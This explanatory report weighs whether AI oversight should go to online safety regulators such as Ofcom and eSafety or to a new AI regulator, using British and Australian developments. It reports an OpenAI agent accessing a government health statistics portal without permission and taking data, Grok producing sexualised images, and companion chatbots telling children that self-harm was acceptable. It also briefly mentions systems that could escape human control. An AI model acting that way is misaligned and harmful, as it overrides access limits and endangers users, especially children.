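# Should AI oversight go to existing online safety regulators or to a new body?

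## The choice and the bodies involved

A government that wants to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) can give the work to an existing regulator, pass a law to create an AI regulator, or split the work between the two. The usual existing candidate is an online safety regulator, a public body that enforces duties on internet services to protect users from illegal or harmful material. Britain has Ofcom, the communications regulator, and Australia has the eSafety Commissioner. An AI regulator's main job would be to set and enforce rules for AI.

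Britain and Australia both faced this choice in late 2026. On 8 December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on bringing more chatbots under the law that Ofcom enforces (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Four weeks earlier, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced plans for a separate AI safety regulator. He was responding to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) got into a government health statistics portal without permission (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

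These are only partly opposite answers to the same question. The British plan deals with what chatbots produce for their users, while the Australian one deals with how companies build and control their most capable models. Australia has also done much the same as Britain proposes. *Australia passes online safety law* (ABC News, 2026) reported that on 25 November its Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law, which sets minimum safety standards for games, apps and AI chatbots. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported that the law enlarges the eSafety Commissioner's powers. In about two weeks, Australia promised a new regulator and widened the existing one's remit, which is the set of services, harms and powers that a law assigns to a regulator.

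### How online safety regulation works

Ofcom's task, according to its *Online Safety* (2025), is to make sure companies "have effective systems in place to protect users from harm". It does not rule on single posts. The eSafety Commissioner does some of this work on systems too, but can also order a company to take down particular material. The work on systems follows a fixed series of steps, which can be illustrated with a social media company that has built an image generator into its app.

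Parliament set the duties in Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act applies to services that let people share material with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Sharing and search services have to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Pornography services have to keep children out with effective age checks. The duties depend on the kind of service, not the kind of technology. The image generator falls under the Act because users can post its pictures for others to see.

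The company then assesses its own risk. It has to work out how likely people are to use the generator for things like sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, and which features of the app make that easier. Regulators leave this step to companies because companies know their products and hold the data on how people use them. The weakness is that a company may prefer to find a low risk.

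Codes turn the general duty into specific measures. Ofcom writes them in Britain, and a company that adopts the measures in a code counts as having met the duty. A company may protect users in another way, but must then show that it works. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in 2026, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that the regulator had spent a year and a half writing codes. He said that until a code exists, Ofcom has nothing to measure a company's response against and cannot start enforcement. Ofcom has continued to write rules. In November 2026, its *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) set out tougher ones for sites and apps.

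In Australia, industry bodies draft online safety codes and the eSafety Commissioner decides whether to register them. One set already covers AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. If a companion can generate sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material, its provider has to confirm that a user is 18 or older before giving access to that material, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. The law firm Mallesons points out in *Digital duty of care* (2026) that the draft duty of care on which the government consulted until 22 September 2026 would replace these codes.

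Regulators check what companies are doing by sending information notices, which companies must answer by law. eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* resulted from such notices. In 2024 the Commissioner required Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to answer questions every six months about child sexual abuse material on their services. Ofcom has a similar power under the Online Safety Act.

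If the answers or outside reports suggest a breach, the regulator investigates. Ofcom gathers evidence, sends the company a provisional decision and considers its reply before making the decision final. This stage can matter a great deal with AI because the regulator may not understand the product at the start. Ofcom opened an investigation into X after Grok, the social network's chatbot, produced sexualised images of people. Cheshire told the committee that until the investigation began "we did not know; it just appeared". Companies can also challenge the regulator in court, and by his account Meta had sued Ofcom three times.

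The last step is a fine, which Ofcom can set at up to £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In Australia, a company that breaches a direction to comply with a code faces up to A$49.5 million per breach. The November law raises the maximum to 5% of global revenue for breaches of the new duty. The government had proposed A$109 million, but the Greens, whose Senate votes it needed, negotiated the higher figure.

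### Ofcom

Parliament created Ofcom through the Office of Communications Act 2002. At the end of 2003 Ofcom took over the work of five older regulators of telecoms, broadcasting and radio spectrum, and in 2011 it added the postal service. Its online safety role came much later. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records that Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told a House of Lords inquiry that the government produced its white paper on online harms while he was in office in 2018 and 2019. The Online Safety Act became law in 2023.

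That history explains why Cheshire called Ofcom a "multiregulator". It still regulates phone companies, broadcasters and the post, each under its own law and long-standing practice. Cheshire had dealt with Ofcom at two companies it regulates, the telecoms company BT and the broadcaster Channel 4, and described the regulation there as well established. He said online safety has made Ofcom a very different organisation, because nobody had tried to regulate this field in this way before.

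Ofcom gets most of its money from licence fees and charges on the industries it regulates, and the Online Safety Act also lets it charge the larger online services. A board runs Ofcom. Ministers choose the chair, and the chief executive, currently Dame Melanie Dawes, leads the staff. Both answer questions from committees of MPs, one of which held a hearing with Cheshire on his appointment as chair.

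Ministers do not decide Ofcom's cases, but its independence has limits. It can act only on the harms and with the powers that Parliament has given it, and it has to ask for more when these are not enough. Cheshire told the committee that Ofcom might do so. He also said that he would probably need to discuss his review of Ofcom's online safety work with the Secretary of State before bringing the details to MPs.

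### The eSafety Commissioner

Parliament set up the Australian body in 2015 as the Children's eSafety Commissioner. It began with a small role, taking complaints about the cyberbullying of children and sending take-down notices to social media platforms and their users. *The most important regulator you may have never heard of*, a history by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes it as an independent statutory authority inside the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms.

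Its remit has grown four times since. In 2017 the government extended it from children to all Australians and dropped "Children's" from the name, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *eSafety Commissioner*. The Online Safety Act 2021, in force since January 2022, added a scheme against severe online abuse of adults. A 2024 amendment set a minimum age for social media, according to eSafety's *What we do*, and since December 2025 the Commissioner has enforced a ban on accounts for children under 16. The duty of care came next. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers risk assessments, transparency measures and investigative powers, so Australian practice is moving closer to the British pattern.

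In law, the Commissioner is one person, an independent statutory office holder. ACMA must provide the staff that the Commissioner reasonably requires, according to ACMA and eSafety's *ACMA eSafety annual report 2024–25* (2025), so the office does not employ its own workforce in the usual way. The two bodies submit a joint annual report to Parliament, and the minister issues a statement of expectations on how the office should perform.

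The federal government funds eSafety and sets aside some of the money for specific purposes. The social media age limit, for example, had its own allocation of about A$16 million for 2025–26, according to a freedom of information response (eSafety, 2026). Giving eSafety a new job therefore depends on a budget decision as well as a change in the law, whereas Ofcom can recover costs from the companies it regulates if its law allows.

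This arrangement may be about to change. An independent review of the Online Safety Act made 67 recommendations, some of them on how to govern the office (Minister for Communications, *Report Online Safety Act review released*). In October 2026, McConvey's *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* reported a proposal to replace the single Commissioner with a group. The timing is awkward because the current Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has a term ending on 15 January 2027 (Australian Government Directory, *eSafety Commissioner*), less than two months after Parliament passed the largest addition to the job.

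### What "AI oversight" can mean

People who argue about who should oversee AI often have different work in mind, and it helps to separate three jobs.

One job is policing what AI services show people, as in the Grok case. The harm lay in the images people could see on X, and the remedy is to make the service stop producing or spreading them. This is the job closest to what online safety regulators already do. Even so, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone version of Grok in the same way as X. A standalone chatbot does not search the live internet or let users share content with each other, so it is not among the services the Online Safety Act covers.

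Another job is policing AI products in use, which can cause harm through what they do or decide, even if nobody sees illegal content. For example, a shop might use software to set each customer's price from data about that customer, a practice called surveillance pricing. The Australian government has proposed to look at this under consumer law, according to its Attorney-General's Department. The same plan gives privacy reform to the Attorney-General and AI safety at work to the employment minister. Online safety regulators have no obvious claim to any of this work, and an AI regulator would have to take it from, or share it with, bodies that know shops and workplaces well.

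The third job is overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before and after their release. The break-in at the Australian portal shows why this job is different. On 18 June 2026, the OpenAI agent took information from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company did not tell the government until September. Nobody had posted anything and no user had seen harmful material, so the usual tools of online safety barely applied. It was unclear whether the agent's actions had broken any Australian law. Frontier AI oversight looks at how developers secure and test their models, and how quickly they report problems.

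Policing content and policing products are both deployment-level oversight, meaning rules on a product or service that uses AI, applied where people encounter it. Frontier oversight is mostly model-level oversight, meaning rules on how a model is developed, tested and released, whatever products later use it. Some cases involve both levels. Grok's images reached people through a social network, but the failure also involved which images the model would generate, so either kind of regulator could reasonably have taken an interest.

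### The options

Widening an existing remit means adding services, harms or powers to a law that a regulator already enforces. This can start quickly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave British ministers a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, and they plan to use it through regulations in 2027, without another full Act. It is less clear how far such additions can go, since a law built around user-generated content and search results is poorly suited to rules on testing models.

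Creating an AI regulator means writing a new law, hiring staff and giving them powers. Australia's planned body would monitor whether frontier developers comply with new standards and could penalise those that do not. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the body would work with the country's existing AI Safety Institute.

A divided model has a central AI body handle some tasks while existing regulators keep the rest. The central body can be powerful or weak. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes an Office of AI in the prime minister's department that would coordinate the design of standards and AI work across government. That role does not include issuing fines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), another kind of central body, tests advanced models but has no enforcement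 powers. If Australia carries out all its plans, with eSafety responsible for chatbots and a new regulator for frontier developers, it will have a divided model.

Two dangers come up in arguments over all of these options. The first is regulatory overload, in which a regulator has more duties than its staff, money or attention can cover. An overloaded regulator may formally keep every duty but open cases late, drop the difficult ones or neglect its older work.

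Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards its industry's interests and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on companies for information, or hope to work for them later, can come to see problems as the companies do.

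## The case for widening online safety regulators' remit

People who want online safety regulators to oversee AI usually begin with the harm chatbots are doing to users now. The most serious complaints concern sexual conversations with children, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, and child abuse images. Ofcom and the eSafety Commissioner already police this kind of material on other online services, and proponents argue that it would be odd to send it to a different regulator because a machine had produced it.

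Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, made this case in February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. He thought the Online Safety Act already covered much of the risk from chatbots, according to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The government had found one gap, standalone chatbots, and was seeking powers to close it. It had also made self-harm and suicide content a priority offence, so platforms and any chatbots the Act covers have to look for it rather than just wait for complaints.

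Narayan also welcomed a shift in international discussions from long-term risks to the harms people experience today. Much of the case for widening online safety regulators' remit depends on sharing that priority, because a regulator of harmful content offers little to someone who worries most about AI agents breaking into government systems.

Existing regulators also have powers they can use straight away. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights he was confident that Ofcom's fines would work (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Against companies with little business in Britain to lose, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service, though it had not yet tested that power when Breeze gave evidence.

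Online safety regulators also already deal with many of the companies that make chatbots. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which eSafety has questioned regularly since 2024, all make them, and X has Grok, which Ofcom was already investigating. Breeze said that big technology companies had responded encouragingly to regulation and that Ofcom often gets results by supervising them without formal enforcement. A regulator that has years of a company's answers has a head start over a new body. The advantage is smaller with companies that only make chatbots, some of which are tiny, because Ofcom or eSafety would have to get to know them from scratch, as a new body would.

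### AI as a general-purpose technology

The argument for having existing regulators oversee all of AI is that AI is a general-purpose technology, which people use for unrelated things throughout the economy. The usual comparison is with electricity. No single body regulates all its uses, and hospital equipment, trains and kettles each have their own safety rules.

One argument for relying on existing regulators is that the danger an AI system poses depends largely on the job it does. A system that misreads a scan and one that sends sexual messages to a child might run on the same model, but a regulator needs to understand medicine to judge the first and child protection to judge the second. Existing regulators already have that knowledge, so on this view governments should regulate AI through them, in the fields where people use it.

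The British government wants existing regulators to oversee most AI systems. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that the government believed "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Harper, a Conservative who served in the previous government, asked why ministers had dropped their commitment to a law covering all sectors. She replied that AI has many applications and that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

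Narayan went further and compared AI to statistical methods, telling the committee that a company has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an older technique. He thought AI was much more like the internet than like medicine, which supporters of a new regulator prefer as a comparison.

The case for relying on existing regulators predates ChatGPT. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethical standards, opposed creating a separate AI regulator. Global Legal Post's *UK government advisory body rules out setting up an AI regulator* quoted one of the committee's witnesses, the Oxford professor Helen Margetts, who said people often ask for a "new, shiny" regulator when "there is a lot of expertise already in the regulators". However, the committee was reviewing AI in public services, before anyone was asking who should regulate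 a chatbot with millions of users. It also warned that every regulator would have to adapt to the challenges AI poses in its own sector.

Ofcom has not endorsed the argument. Breeze said AI might be a general-purpose technology, which governments usually leave to the sectors where its effects are most acute, or it might be closer to pharmaceuticals and need more specific regulation. He did not choose between them and called the matter "a very live debate". He asked only that any co-ordinating body delegate to Ofcom the issues it knows well. Harder cases, such as whether a chatbot offers companionship or therapy, would still need sorting out. This arrangement would fit a divided model at least as well as an expanded Ofcom.

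The general-purpose argument also supports less than its proponents sometimes want. It is a good reason to leave medical AI with medical regulators and chatbots with Ofcom, but not to put Ofcom in charge of AI in general, which would break the principle that regulators should stick to the fields they know. The strongest version of the case is therefore that online safety regulators should take on only the AI services that talk to the public or make images for them, and other regulators should oversee the rest.

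Even then, the existing regulators must together leave no gaps. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan about the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that its predecessor had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen one for the whole economy, that ministers had instead worked through particular harms, and that he could not speak for regulators outside his department. Breeze could not immediately think of a harm that all three regulators giving evidence that day would miss, but he mentioned "edge cases" on or beyond the boundary of Ofcom's remit.

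Britain does not fully follow the principle either. AISI had tested more than 30 models by June, according to Lloyd, and it does some of this testing before release, when nobody is using the model yet.

### Speed

In the Lords, Harper opposed a single AI regulator and wanted a short law giving existing regulators a duty to apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. His main concern was time, and he did not want a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time".

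The Act shows how slowly a new regime can arrive, which is a reason to build on one that already exists. But it also shows that giving an existing regulator a large new job can take years. Ofcom was already established when it took on online safety, and it still had to wait for the law and then write the codes.

Small additions are faster, though not instant. The power over more chatbots that Narayan described in February 2026 should lead to regulations in 2027.

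Australia did something similar without a new Act. In July 2024, eSafety told the online industry to develop stronger protections for children. According to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, the Commissioner registered the last six of the resulting codes in September 2025, after finding that they created "appropriate community safeguards". The protections against AI companions were in force by March 2026, about 20 months after the instruction.

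### eSafety and AI companions

eSafety's work on AI companions is the best evidence for this position, because it shows an online safety regulator applying its existing powers to a new kind of AI product.

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to the companies behind four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, requiring them to explain how they had protected children between July and September. It warned that a company that failed to comply risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The questions covered age checks, staffing, moderation and how the companies handled prompts and outputs. Some were about the models themselves, including their training data and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

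eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, described serious gaps. None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age. Chub AI had no tools for catching child abuse material, self-harm content or pornography in what its models produced, and Nomi did not check half of its models' outputs for new child abuse material. When a Nomi user repeatedly prompted for such material, the company suspended the account for seven days. Before Chub AI left Australia, users who searched for some of its companions got a message saying that the law restricted the content and suggesting a VPN, a tool that can hide which country a user is in.

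eSafety also surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion, which it estimated at around 200,000 children. The table sets out how many had used each service, how many safety staff each company reported, and what changed afterwards.

| Service | Children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | Safety staff, September 2025 | Change in Australia by March 2026 |
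|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 37 | Introduced age checks and ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 1% | 6.5 | Stopped free access |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | None | Blocked Australian users |
| Nomi | 0.3% | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | Promised further age checks |

It is hard to say how much the notices caused these changes, though the result looks impressive for a set of questions. eSafety presented the changes as positive developments that followed the notices. But by its account, Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before the notices went out, so the notice can't explain that decision. Earlier contact with eSafety or the codes registered in September might. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from American parents. Chai told eSafety that it had no free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before the last codes took effect, which looks more like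 a response to the codes than to the notices. Requiring a subscription probably puts off some children, but it doesn't check their age.

Since 9 March, the codes have let eSafety enforce rules on companion services as well as ask them questions. The services must have age checks for explicit material and provide information about crisis and mental health services. If a company breaches a direction to comply, eSafety can seek the A$49.5 million penalty in the Federal Court.

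eSafety has already used the codes against AI services, although the cases it has publicised mostly concern other products. About two months after the codes began, eSafety (2026) issued a direction to a "nudify" service, which turns photographs of real people into sexual images. Its enforcement register has an entry dated 16 June 2026 for an unnamed service without the required age checks on AI-generated material, according to eSafety. The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that after enforcement action, eight of the most widely used nudify services had left Australia or brought in age restrictions and stricter standards. That is probably better evidence of the regulator's reach than the companion notices, because eSafety took action against those services and the changes followed.

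### Objections to eSafety's approach

The most obvious weakness is that eSafety relied on the companies' answers without technical testing, and some of those answers are hard to reconcile with its findings. eSafety listed Chai among the services that did not refer users to help when they mentioned self-harm. Chai claimed that it switched such users to a different model, which offered them resources and tried to calm the situation. Resolving this conflict would require testing the app.

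According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the skills and powers to examine AI systems themselves. Defenders of a wider remit can fairly answer that Parliament could give eSafety those powers, but this would mean expanding its powers as well as the number of services it covers.

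The notices also went only to the companies that run the apps. Members of online developer communities had adapted and shared all of Chub AI's models, and two-thirds of Nomi's were unmodified commercial models. eSafety acknowledged that a company using someone else's model may not know what data went into it. eSafety can still hold that company responsible for filtering prompts and outputs, which is how the point-of-use approach is meant to work, but it learned much less about the companies that built the models.

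The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, objects to the Australian regulator's action on chatbots altogether. AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025) argued that there was little evidence of chatbot use and harm in Australia and that politicians gained from appearing to support worried parents. Its best example was the education minister's claim that chatbots were bullying children and telling them to kill themselves, which he made at the launch of a government-commissioned review of bullying that did not mention chatbots. AEI also doubted that anyone had shown AI companions to be worse for children than human ones.

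eSafety's survey came out after that criticism and answers part of it. Use is clearly widespread. Among children who had used an assistant or companion, 3% said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. On eSafety's estimate of two million users, that would be about 60,000 children. But these are children's own reports, and the figure combines assistants with companions, so it can't show that the four companion apps were especially dangerous. In fact, most of the children had only used assistants, and the notices covered none of those. Nor did the survey compare chatbots with human friends, so AEI's last question is still open.

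AEI also described the Commissioner as a public servant carrying out a high-profile government policy rather than an independent regulator. She is legally an independent office holder, but that does not fully answer the complaint, which is about the job Parliament has given her. AEI credited the office with giving parents practical advice, but thought its regulatory work was crowding that out.

Free speech objections have also grown louder with the new duty of care. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, ABC News reported. The American ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. eSafety replied that internet companies rely on engagement to make money, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet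 bill chilling free speech*. That may give them a reason not to remove too much, but it does not make the definitions clearer.

The objection is fairly weak against the companion codes, which cover recognisable kinds of material and let adults keep access to it. It is stronger against an amendment that the independent MP Kate Chaney proposed and the lower house added to the duty of care bill. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported that the amendment extends the bill's harms to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of human relationships. Children could still use chatbots, but eSafety will find it much harder to decide when a friendly chatbot starts to foster dependence than to check whether a service asks for proof of age, which is fairly easy.

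## The case for a new AI regulator

Supporters of a new regulator rarely deny that Ofcom or eSafety can police what chatbots show people, but they worry more about the problems that would remain. Some harms from AI are no regulator's responsibility, no British regulator can stop a dangerous model before its release, and people wronged by an AI system may struggle to find out who is responsible. At least 13 British regulators have a remit that touches on AI, but none works only on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

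### Harms that fall between regulators

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that health regulators covered AI well but that other fields, such as social security, were weaker. She gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the people it identified had not left for good. Some might have come back over the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight.

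The EHRC can act if errors like these unfairly affect a particular group, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can act on the misuse of personal records. Neither is responsible for deciding how accurate a benefits system must be before officials use it. Stephenson thought fields like this might need additional regulation, but she wanted the government to fund the existing regulators properly first.

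Her other example was an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software, which worked less well on black faces, did not recognise him. The Equality Act already protected him, but he had no obvious way to complain short of an expensive court case, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. A regulator with a complaints desk would probably have helped him more than a new right.

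Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who now chairs the committee, asked at the same hearing who regulated software that claims to read people's emotions from their faces or bodies. William Malcolm of the ICO went straight on to Sobel's next question, about AI agents. He accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models", the general models that other companies build products on. The ICO's powers cover personal data, and even those are hard to apply to AI. For instance, people can ask a company to delete their data, but a trained model cannot delete what it has learned.

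Some gaps are deliberate. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the committee that he knew of no British organisation that regulates legal disinformation. Parliament had decided to leave such material out of the Online Safety Act except where it harms children. A new AI regulator would have no more power over it than Ofcom does unless Parliament reversed that decision.

The government says people already have several ways to seek a remedy. Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that these include the civil courts, the ICO, employment law and complaints about online platforms. Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked whether these would be enough if AI caused harm on a massive scale. Narayan said some worked much better than others, and that he worried about offenders automating faster than the people trying to stop them.

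At the same hearing, Dame Chi Onwurah asked who was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government. Narayan said that each department was responsible for its own, and that the Government Digital Service worked on shared standards. He could not say what powers the Service had to enforce them. This exchange is probably better evidence for a new regulator than any of the individual cases, because the minister for AI could not describe the whole system.

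### Checking models before release

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, asked the regulators whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said organisations planning higher-risk uses of personal data had to consult the ICO, but the ICO had no veto. Breeze later told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom found its contact with AISI very helpful "because we do not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the stage when companies design and train models.

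Three weeks later, Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a system. Narayan pointed to the conditions the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions, and said that regulators in most other fields check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies. For testing before release, he relied on AISI. He said that no other institute in the world had comparable access to unreleased models, and that he saw no reason to change its design.

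Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in June that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their models' safeguards because of findings from AISI's voluntary tests, according to Parallel Parliament. But companies can withdraw from the tests, and AISI cannot make them act on the findings.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this criticism in detail in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. They praised AISI's research but stressed that AISI "is not a regulator". They argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or prevail when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety. They listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, nobody has a legal right of access to models or the power to halt a release, and companies do not have to report incidents or let outsiders verify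 their safety claims. The MPs also wanted controls on models that companies use internally before release, which a regulator of public products would never see.

These gaps are a strong argument for new powers but a weaker one for a new organisation. The MPs' five suggested approaches include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, but not a new regulator. Parliament could give the missing powers to AISI or share them among existing regulators.

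Splitting pre-release checks among existing regulators would be awkward, because one frontier model can help with hacking, write medical advice and produce sexual images. If every regulator had its own veto, a developer might need a dozen approvals for one release. A single examiner makes more sense at this stage. AISI already has the skills, but companies might become less open with it if it could also fine them. Supporters of a legal right of access can reply that testers should not have to depend on a company's goodwill.

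A single body could also build expertise that each regulator would otherwise have to hire separately. Ofcom has around 60 AI and machine learning experts, but a small regulator cannot recruit on that scale. AISI shows that government can attract such people when it gives them one job and lets them work on the newest models. Although an AI regulator's engineers could tell whether a chatbot's filters work, they would still need child protection experts to say what the filters should stop. The expertise argument is therefore much stronger for model-level oversight than for deployment-level oversight.

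### The medicines analogy

Chakrabarti argued for a new regulator by comparing AI with medicines. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the drug industry, like AI, was "big business, lots of jobs", and could do enormous good but also a lot of damage. No developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Medicines, like AI, raise privacy and human rights questions that other bodies handle, but nobody thinks this makes the medicines regulator unnecessary. By the same reasoning, Britain should have an AI regulator even though the ICO and EHRC already deal with parts of the subject.

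The last step is the most useful because it answers the claim that a new body would merely duplicate existing ones. The comparison also holds in other ways. Patients cannot judge whether a drug is safe, and the people affected by an AI system usually cannot see how it reached its result. In both cases, the maker knows the most about the product, and a mistake can affect many people before anyone notices.

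Medicines law also puts the main burden of proof on the maker rather than the prescribing doctor. The committee found that British law on AI, by contrast, mostly leaves responsibility with the organisations that use a system.

However, the features Chakrabarti listed are too general to settle the matter. They are equally true of electricity, which has no single regulator for all its uses. Narayan preferred to compare AI to the internet. The comparison is slightly awkward for a minister defending existing arrangements, because Parliament eventually decided that the internet needed a regulator too, although it gave the job to an existing one.

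AI models differ from drugs most clearly in what a regulator would be approving. A drug company seeks permission to sell a substance for particular conditions, and trials test whether it works for them. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses. Examiners can check whether it will help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, but they cannot test everything that millions of people may ask it to do.

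A drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, whereas companies keep updating their AI models. Even in medicine, expert advice on AI has not relied on a single test at the start. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wrote its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) largely with Britain's medicines regulator in mind, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which already deals with medical AI. The commission wants a staged rollout with continuous monitoring, and stronger enforcement powers for the agency, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026).

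Another difference is that a medicines regulator can recall a bad batch, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run once it is published. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that such models are difficult to control after release, and that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's legal reach. Checks before release are therefore more valuable, but also harder for one medium-sized country to impose.

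The analogy fits frontier AI best, because a handful of companies make large, identifiable releases that examiners can test for specific dangers. It applies poorly to a shop's pricing software or an email spam filter.

American legal scholars had proposed similar regulators before chatbots were in wide use. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Companies selling uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means that a victim would not have to prove carelessness, while certified systems would face more limited liability. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed that some of the most dangerous algorithms should need approval before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. Scherer's version avoids some of the problems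 with the medicines model, since somebody is still liable if the agency misses a danger or never examines a product. But it relies on courts being able to connect a harm to a system, which is often difficult with AI.

### The Joint Committee's proposal

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights published the fullest British case for a new regulator. Its inquiry, which began in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. The witnesses included Narayan and people from universities, campaign groups, technology companies and regulators. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, advised the committee. The committee made 20 recommendations and 39 other findings, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

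The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators tackle some AI harms, but no single body co-ordinates them, and the committee concluded that people would be harmed in the gaps without getting redress. It also thought that powerful developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a fault.

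The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a single, independent regulator with its own statute. Anyone worried about a use of AI could go to it, and it would monitor harms and risks across the economy. It would write codes of practice, require companies to be open about their systems and punish those that broke the rules. Sobel said it should set policy and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". According to Rijo, it would also be able to pull systems off the market.

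The regulator would work under a new AI Bill that puts heavier duties on riskier systems. Using AI to plan a party would be subject to few rules. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks. The committee wanted to ban some practices, including software that infers emotions, after a public consultation on the details. Rijo reported that the ban would also cover very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those that could escape human control.

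The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent their release. It also noted that AISI has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. These findings match the regulators' own evidence and are the best-supported part of the case for a new regulator.

The proposal's breadth is more questionable. One body would take a complaint from a courier locked out of an app and also judge whether a new model might escape human control. These jobs need very different staff. Complaints like the courier's are small and numerous, and mostly fall under laws that the EHRC and ICO already enforce. Judging new models involves a few very technical decisions about companies that may be based abroad. A regulator that did both could end up neglecting one of them. A central desk that passed complaints to the right regulator would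 solve much of the courier's problem at far less cost, but only if that regulator then took the case.

The government had two months to respond. Nine days after publication, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was replying to a letter from Byrne, not to the Joint Committee, and he neither accepted nor ruled out a new regulator. In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers had promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but more than two years later, as Rijo noted, no bill had appeared.

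### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

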